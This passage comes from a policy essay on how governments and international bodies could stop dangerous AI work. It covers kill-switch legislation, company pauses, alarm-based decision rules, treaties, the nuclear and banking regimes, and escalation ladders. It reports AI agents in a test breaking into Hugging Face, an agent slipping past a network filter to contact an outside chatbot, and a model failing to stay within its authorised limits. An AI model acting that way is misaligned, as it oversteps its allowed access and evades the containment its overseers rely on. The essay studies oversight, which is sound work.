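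*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that defying an emergency order under the bill would cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company in the earlier example, which gains $50 million for each day its model is on sale early, could pay that and still make money, though few boards would openly defy such an order. The bill's limited scope is a bigger problem. It excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

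### The Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own pauses

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as pre-release.

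Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but for a week after the attack it didn't know it had a reason to.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, after break-ins by its own models, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

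OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

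So developers can stop expensive work at short notice without a law requiring it. These pauses also covered training and internal use, which the Commerce Department's order mostly didn't restrict. But each company decided for itself which work was too risky and when to restart it, and outsiders couldn't independently confirm that every run had stopped. Both companies had also just suffered embarrassing failures, so their conduct that summer isn't a good guide to what they would do if the only warning were a worrying test result that nobody else had seen.

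### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more practice at stopping a product worldwide. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people aboard. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed within about two days.

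The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded the plane on 13 March. The FAA did the same later that day, after evidence from the crash site and satellite data suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in a similar way.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, has no power to ground aircraft. Each country controls its own airspace, so it can ban an aircraft there without waiting for the agency or the US Federal Aviation Administration. Countries could similarly block access to a released model. But they can't use this approach to stop a training run in another country, which may endanger them without crossing their border.

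After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. The House Transportation Committee made the estimate public in December 2019.

The grounding also took much longer to lift than to impose. The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, and Chinese airlines didn't fly passengers on it again until January 2023. Boeing estimated its direct costs at about $20 billion.

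### When an alarm justifies a stop

A simple rule for deciding when to stop something is

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, H is its size and C is the cost of stopping. The rule assumes for now that stopping prevents all of the harm.

Suppose an international AI body tests models for an ability that would lead to $20 billion of damage, and one model in 100 has it. (These numbers are invented.) The test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and, wrongly, for 5% of the safe ones. For every 10,000 models, the results would be:

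| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

If a month's stop costs $500 million and gives the company time to remove the danger, it is worth the cost after an alarm, when it prevents $3.1 billion of expected damage (a 15.4% chance of $20 billion). The expected damage is only $200 million before the test and about $21 million if the model passes, which is too little to justify a stop. The body should therefore stop a model after every alarm, even though about 85% of the models it stops will not be dangerous.

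Sometimes a stop prevents only part of the harm, because someone else has a copy of the weights or a less careful rival releases something similar. If the stop prevented only a tenth of the damage, it would save $310 million, less than its $500 million cost. This is another example of Karnofsky's inaction risk and a strong reason for countries to coordinate stops.

False alarms also reduce the body's authority. If it tests 20 models a year, it will raise about one false alarm a year and one correct alarm every five or six years. There is a 40% chance that in its first five years it stops several safe models and no dangerous ones. Even a correct alarm may look false afterwards, because if the company fixes the fault during the stop, no disaster happens and critics can argue that none was ever likely.

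Suppose governments obey every order at first, but each false alarm makes them ten percentage points less likely to obey over the next ten years. The body would raise about 12 alarms in that time, two of them correct. If governments obeyed every order, the stops would be worth about $30 billion after their costs, so each false alarm would reduce the value of future stops by about $3 billion. Since 85% of alarms are false, the average loss per alarm would be about $2.6 billion, nearly as much as the average stop gains. Nobody knows how quickly governments would lose patience, but a body that ignored this loss would stop models too readily.

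The body could hold a model for a week while a second team tests it, and continue the stop only if the second test also raises an alarm. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, this cuts the number of safe models stopped for a full month from 495 to about 25. It also lets through nine additional dangerous models, and with these numbers the extra damage roughly equals the savings from shorter stops. The body would still gain authority, because about 77% of the longer stops would be justified. But two teams that use the same questions will often make the same mistake, so the second test needs to be substantially different from the first.

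If the damage could instead reach $2 trillion, a model that passed the test would still carry about $2.1 billion of expected damage. The rule would then favour stopping every model for a month, including those that passed, if a month was enough to remove the remaining danger. People who want a general halt often reason like this, though they usually think the halt would need to last far longer. Their opponents can dispute the one-in-100 estimate, the $2 trillion figure, or the idea that a halt would reduce the danger rather than move it elsewhere.

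### Treaties with a power to stop

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development, but only if it found the risks unacceptable.

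Computing power is a convenient trigger because regulators can count chips and measure how much a training run uses. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and proposals differ on where to set the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Better algorithms also let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators should review it as often as every couple of months, much more often than governments usually amend treaties.

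The treaty would still need evaluations to show which models are dangerous, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about who should have the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make bioweapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. In the invented example, regulators who had to prove danger couldn't act on an alarm that is right 15% of the time, while developers who had to prove safety might never get permission to continue.

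The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, favours halting work towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work) without waiting for a warning sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

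Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and inspectors would monitor how they used them. Sixteen H100s running day and night at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would pose little threat by itself. But a cheat could combine many small clusters or find a method that needs less computing. The agreement would also ban research towards superintelligence, to stop people from finding such methods. This ban would be much harder to check, because researchers can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

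Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. The agreement's great advantage is that it would work even if nobody could design a reliable test for dangerous models. But the world would give up better models, and whatever medical or scientific progress they might bring, for as long as the halt lasted, which is a far greater loss than a month's delay to one model. Under a conditional treaty, the world would give up much less, but the treaty could fail if a dangerous model passed its audit.

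Neither treaty would bind a state that refused to join. If milder measures failed, Karnofsky's IAIA might recommend that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. Except in self-defence, a lawful attack would normally need UN Security Council approval, which the United States and China can each veto.

The decision rule requires much better evidence for an attack than for a pause. Suppose bombing a data centre would prevent $2 trillion of damage if the alarm was right, but had a 5% chance of starting a war that did $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost of the attack is $500 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being right. A single alarm, with a 15% chance of being right, wouldn't justify the attack, but two independent alarms would, because they raise the chance to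 77%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer has copies of the weights elsewhere, in which case the attackers might start the war without stopping the model.

An attack could also speed up the work it was meant to stop. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's leaders had hesitated to build a weapon until then, and that they responded to the attack with a secret and more determined programme. Karnofsky worries that a warning alone could provoke a similar reaction, because a government that learns how dangerous a rival's system might be could decide to deploy its own first. He therefore wants whoever approaches a government about drastic measures to already know that government well.

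## What can the body do when a government protects its companies?

Short of force, an international AI body can usually stop a company only by persuading a government to do it. The European Commission is an exception, because the EU's member states have given it direct power over companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization couldn't ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and its counterpart for shipping, the International Maritime Organization, can't detain a ship. Both audit governments and leave other governments to act on the results.

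A government that wants to shield its AI companies can refuse entry to inspectors, forbid the companies to hand over documents, or threaten countries that penalise them. It might do this because it thinks the body is wrong, because its army depends on the companies, or because it fears that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival. Regimes in nuclear power, banking and stock markets have all faced governments like this.

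### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declarations by counting fuel, taking samples and reading records. If something is wrong, the agency's board of 35 states can find the country non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes them.

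In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. North Korea refused the agency's request to see two more sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but didn't penalise it. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported it again in February 2003, and again the Council imposed no sanctions.

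The UN Security Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea has tested five more since. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the existing ones. The inspectors were not at fault, because they had spotted the problem 14 years before the first test.

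Diplomats can sometimes write an agreement so that a veto cannot block sanctions, as they did with Iran. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from December 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour, and lifted most of them under a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. However, Russia and China called the move invalid, and no procedure can make them enforce the sanctions.

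Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants an AI safety body modelled on the IAEA, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that could monitor compliance remotely by cryptographic means, which might bother governments less than visiting inspectors. But North Korea's case suggests that detection isn't the hardest part. According to Trager, Harack and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council want to keep other countries from getting such weapons. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, and either could veto any penalty.

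### Blacklists and banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that sets standards against money laundering, can act without the Security Council. Its recommendations aren't binding, but experts evaluate each country's laws and whether officials apply them. A country with serious gaps goes on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan, and the worst cases, including Iran and North Korea, go on a separate blacklist.

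The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks enforce FATF's standards. Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* describes how foreign banks move money and services away from a country on FATF's list. The country's own banks then find it harder to borrow abroad, so they press their government for stricter laws, and the government passes them. FATF doesn't have to punish anyone, as long as banks treat its list as a warning about risk.

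A listing can be costly. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's annual output. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is $7.6 billion. But countries with weak financial rules often have other problems that drive investors away, and the effect of these is hard to separate from the effect of the list.

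Other researchers doubt that governments comply because of banks. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), reports results that call the market explanation into question, and says that earlier findings do too. Governments might change their laws because a listing embarrasses them, or because they expect trouble from the US government. If governments comply because of banks, an AI body needs customers and investors who will drop a listed country's developers. If they comply out of embarrassment, a list might be enough, but only for governments that care what the others think.

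FATF's treatment of the United States is less encouraging. In 2016 its evaluators gave the country their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF didn't list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Banks would struggle to avoid the United States anyway, because they use dollars for much of their business. FATF also works by consensus, which makes it hard to list a country with powerful allies. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never put it on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

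### Audits of Chinese companies

American law requires a federal board to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. China refused to let the board inspect firms there, saying that the firms' papers might contain state secrets. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

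About 250 Chinese companies, together worth around $1 trillion, were at risk. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities agreed to give the board access. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by two firms that the board had chosen. In December the board announced that it had received complete access, which lifted the threat. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

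So a government that had refused inspections for years allowed them within two years of the law. The threat was believable because it would take effect by a set date unless the board got access, and because American investors could buy other shares if Chinese ones were no longer available. The demand was also narrow, since China had to let inspectors read auditors' files but didn't have to change how it supervised the companies.

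Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. These may have been the companies whose files China least wanted foreigners to read. If an AI body made market access depend on inspection, the developers closest to their government might likewise leave the market and go uninspected.

### Certifying countries

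Trager and colleagues propose using market access to enforce AI safety. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. To qualify, a country might have to license every training run above 10²⁴ operations, the companies that do such training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It would also have to show that its regulator could enforce these rules. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

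Aviation already has something similar. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator didn't meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law, and the restriction ended in September 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, however well run, so they all had a reason to want a better regulator.

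Punishing another country also hurts the country that does it, so each government would prefer that others did it. To address this, the plan would let the IAIO refuse to certify a country unless its own laws already contained the trade bans. The penalty would then apply by default, as with the sanctions on Iran, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

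One source cited for the plan is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It covered 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, except for those on trade and finance. This supports the plan less than it seems to, because countries that sign a trade treaty often gain by keeping it. The success of trade treaties therefore doesn't show that a trade ban would make a safety treaty work. But the review also found that enforcement provisions were the one design choice that might improve other kinds of treaty.

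The trade bans would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airport can turn away a plane, but a German engineer can use an uncertified model over the internet, and the car she designs with its help looks like any other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests cryptographic receipts that show which version of a model was used for a piece of work. These could help with honest suppliers, but a company that wanted to hide which model it used could leave out the receipt.

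The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exemptions recur in the laws it examined. A government could therefore exempt a project by placing it under the defence ministry. This would be easier for a model that only a few hundred people use than for a product with millions of customers.

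National regulators would inspect their own companies, because governments fear that a foreign inspector could be a spy. This makes the plan more acceptable to the US and Chinese governments, but a government that wants to protect its companies could run a lenient regulator. The IAIO would have to detect this by auditing the regulator, perhaps without seeing the company files that would prove it.

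### Who could put pressure on the United States or China?

Certification worked on Mexico because Mexico needed the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. Few countries have that kind of leverage over the United States in AI.

Suppose a country's AI companies earn $40 billion a year in profit from foreign customers, and meeting the IAIO's standards would cost them $6 billion (the figures are invented). If the countries in the scheme account for 10% of that profit, staying out costs the companies $4 billion, so their government has no financial reason to join. At 25%, staying out costs $10 billion, and joining is cheaper.

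The threat of a ban works only if the exporting government believes the ban would happen. If the participating countries' hospitals and businesses would lose $20 billion a year without the banned models, that government may expect those countries to back down. The ban would be more believable if it covered only new models and let customers keep the ones they had. Customers would then lose much less, but the developers would still lose sales of their next models.

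The European Union has a law that can keep a model off its market, which is big enough that exclusion would hurt American developers. But the United States has ways to retaliate. Calea Europeană reports that Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said Washington wouldn't let others regulate its companies so heavily that the United States couldn't beat China. European governments also depend on American weapons and intelligence, and negotiators would have that in mind even in a dispute about AI.

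Some smaller allies control supplies that American developers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan made supplies conditional on certification, they could slow the whole industry. Taiwan is very unlikely to try, because it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion. The Netherlands signed the Paris declaration, but ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly.

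China is vulnerable to restrictions on chips, but the United States already restricts them, and threatening to withhold chips that China can't get anyway works poorly. It might work better to offer certified Chinese data centres chips that others can't buy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an American precedent from 2007. Approved buyers, initially in China, could receive sensitive goods without a separate licence each time if they accepted monitoring. Many members of Congress would object to selling China better chips on any terms. The offer would also lose value over time because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

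China and the United States have power over each other. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments made a deal in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned companies. If either government wanted the other to accept inspections of AI developers, it would have something to bargain with. An international body can't make either government want inspections, but it could prepare the inspection methods and act as a referee that both might accept.

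### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government has rejected a global body with real power. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He has also called warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival a hoax, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026). A year before the speech, White House official Michael Kratsios had already told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

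China has been keener on a global organisation, on its own terms. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. He warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. The action plan China published at the same time covered safety, but it emphasised helping developing countries get access to AI and didn't offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese developers. China would gain influence from hosting such an organisation even if the organisation never examined any models.

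The two governments are talking, however. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported, with another exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could matter a great deal if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, because officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But it gives neither country a right to check what the other says.

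A week after Trump's speech, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of the AI Act, said the Commission would still seek an agreement while it applied its own rules, according to mitk.am. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). None of this needs American consent, although the evaluators would need access to American models.

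The November elections gave European officials some hope. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Trump remains in charge of foreign policy until January 2029, and the Senate can approve a treaty only if a president has negotiated one. Congress could still order American regulators to accept a foreign evaluator's work, or pay for a joint testing programme, if it could override a veto or put the measure in a bill that Trump wanted to sign.

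Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027, which gives it a lot of control over their agendas. The EU's own leaders aren't moving very quickly either. After their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin, they agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

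### Starting without them

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a core group of countries adopt safety rules first and that every country eventually join. Trager and colleagues would also accept starting with a small group. Such a group could test the models on sale in its members' markets, warn members about incidents, and agree on standards before a crisis. American and Chinese developers want customers in those countries, so many would probably cooperate to some extent even if their governments didn't. The group would also have staff and working tests ready if a disaster or an election changed the US government's position.

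The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most hopeful precedent for a group that gains members over time. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. China and India stayed out at first, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the phase-out. But the United States and Western Europe, which made most of the chemicals, were members from the beginning. An AI group without the United States and China would be trying to build a similar regime mostly with countries that buy AI rather than make it.

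Critics argue that a regime that covers only some countries would just move dangerous work elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls for harmonised rules, partly to keep companies and their customers from relocating to avoid oversight.

Moving to another country would be expensive for a developer. The company in the earlier example gains $50 million for each day sooner it releases a model. If a move delayed its next model by 90 days, it would lose $4.5 billion, on top of the cost of new buildings and of losing staff who refused to go. A rule that required a 10-day test of two models a year would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would need more than four years to recover the cost of the delay alone. It would also gain nothing by moving if the rule applied to every model sold in the country. A ban on large training runs would give a company more reason to leave, because it couldn't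 do its main work at home. The stricter the rule, the more it matters whether other countries will host the companies that leave.

Even if no company moves, customers and investors may switch to developers in countries without the rules. Climate policy faces the same problem, because a carbon tax in one country can shift steel orders to another. In 2012 the economist Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared 12 computer models of what would happen if only rich countries cut their emissions. On average, emissions elsewhere rose by about 12% of the amount cut. Charging imports for their carbon, which is similar to the trade restrictions Trager and colleagues want, reduced this to about 8%. The models suggest that partial rules would keep most of their benefit, although these are only simulations.

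Leaving some developers uncovered could be more dangerous in AI, because a single careless one might cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are seven frontier developers, each with a 2% chance per year of causing an equally bad accident, and the rules halve that chance for every developer they cover. Covering six would remove six percentage points of risk, so the rules would still reduce the total unless the seventh developer, with its new customers and recruits, reached a yearly risk above 8%. Covering only two would remove two points, and an increase of just 0.4 points at each of the other five would cancel the gain.

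If the United States and China both stayed out, a group of countries that applied its rules only to companies based in its member countries would cover closer to two developers than six. It would do better to apply them to every model sold in its markets, because that would cover American and Chinese developers too. It could also recruit countries with cheap power and large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, which signed the call by Finland and Norway. Developers trying to escape stricter rules at home would then have fewer places to go.

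## In what order should the levers be used, and who checks the body?

An international AI body with all four levers would have to decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) give the best-known answer, which is to persuade first, punish if persuasion fails, and keep a severe sanction in reserve so that companies take the persuasion seriously.

### Persuasion with a threat behind it

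Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's responses as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the bottom, where inspectors persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then escalates to a fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. If the company starts to comply at any point, the regulator forgives it and goes back to persuasion.

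Persuasion takes less time than prosecution, and a mine inspector who always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Persuasion also suits many managers. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, some nursing homes did costly things for their residents even though no inspector would have punished them for not doing so. Managers like these resented being treated as crooks. Friendly inspectors also learned more about problems. A safety manager at a coal mine might take one aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. A researcher at an AI company might do the same after a manager cut a test short.

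But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey only if the government could credibly threaten the 5%. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, punishing cheats probably matters mainly because it keeps other firms compliant.

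A severe sanction doesn't work well by itself. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use that power, and the station knows that. An AI body that could only close data centres would likewise have no believable response to a late incident report.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping an oil rig, but almost never used them and relied on quiet pressure instead. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but concede that the data can't show whether they achieved more than others. Agencies that had grown too close to their industries might also rarely use their powers. Braithwaite has since cited further studies in support, including a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, which concluded that a mix of measures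 probably works best. That conclusion doesn't establish whether regulators should use the measures in this order.

Starting with persuasion fails when a company will deal with the regulator only once, because it can cheat and leave. An AI developer might see itself in that position if it thought its next model would put it permanently ahead. Persuading first is also risky if the first violation could be a disaster. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of enforcement.

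The top sanction can also be too severe. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* argues that a threat of violence at the top can be counterproductive, citing research that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. Overthrowing a government is very different from stopping a training run, but the finding is another reason to doubt that the threat of military force in Karnofsky's scenario would make the IAIA's milder requests more persuasive.

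### Do international agreements need sanctions?

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about regulators within one country. It is more controversial whether sanctions matter much in agreements between countries.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can measure this, because it isn't clear how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait. But they think deliberate violations are rare, and that most apparent breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous, the changes take time, or the government can't do what it promised. A government that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, for example, has to change what power companies and drivers do. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so they would rather improve the treaty and the process for settling disputes about it.

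In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras make few mistakes, even though the district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also tend to choose treaties they can keep without much enforcement.

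In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal, but would gain more by cheating while the other kept its word. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in general, agreements that demand more need stronger penalties. They even question the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, citing research suggesting that it largely wrote down cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

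Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. After 1978 a new agreement required separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly all shipowners complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes's approach can argue that the new rule worked because inspectors could see the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

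Whoever is right, an AI body could copy the tanker rule by requiring companies to deposit their test records before releasing a model. It is much easier to see whether a record is missing than whether a model has helped a poisoner.

Chayes and Chayes's explanation fits much of what went wrong in AI in 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's rules covered unreleased models, companies didn't always know what their agents had done, and regulators were short of staff. Fines alone wouldn't fix any of these problems. The explanation fits less well when a rule is burdensome to follow. Many companies published safety frameworks, which required little sacrifice, but Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and keeping that promise might have made it fall behind its competitors. Downs and colleagues would expect this, though it is only one case.

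Ambiguous rules can also make it easier for a party to declare itself compliant. In the 1980s the United States wanted to develop a missile defence system in space, although a treaty with the Soviet Union banned tests of its components. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against secret rules, which no Soviet lawyer had seen, and concluded that the tests complied. An AI developer that uses unpublished criteria to decide whether it has followed its own safety policy is likewise asking outsiders to trust a judgment they can't check.

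The Downs account has its own problems when applied to AI. In the tariff model, a country punishes cheating by responding in kind. If a government answered a rival's skipped safety tests by letting its own companies skip theirs, it would endanger itself too, so it would need some other penalty, such as withholding chips. The model also assumes that the cheating is deliberate and that there will be time to punish it. A company that hasn't noticed its AI agents breaking into a hospital isn't deliberately cheating, and a penalty imposed after a catastrophe can't undo it.

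A treaty doesn't always have to specify the penalty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that some American–Soviet arms agreements held partly because each side expected the other to respond to a serious breach, even though the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions. An agreement between the United States and China might work the same way, if each could detect what the other was doing.

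### From a first warning to a stop

A fixed escalation ladder would also have to be fast enough for AI. Here is how it might work for an invented company that skips a 60-day test of whether its model can help people make pathogens:

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | The company releases the model | one week |
| 10 January | After a tip from an employee, the body asks for the test records | three weeks |
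| 31 January | The reply is incomplete, so the body sends a formal warning | 30 days |
| 1 March | The body orders an audit and starts choosing auditors | two weeks |
| 15 March | The auditors start work | eight weeks |
| 10 May | The auditors send the company a draft to correct | three weeks |
| 31 May | The body publishes the finding and recommends a fine | 30 days |
| 30 June | A national regulator fines the company and tells it to withdraw the model | one month |
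| 31 July | The company has not withdrawn it, so the body recommends a stop | four weeks |
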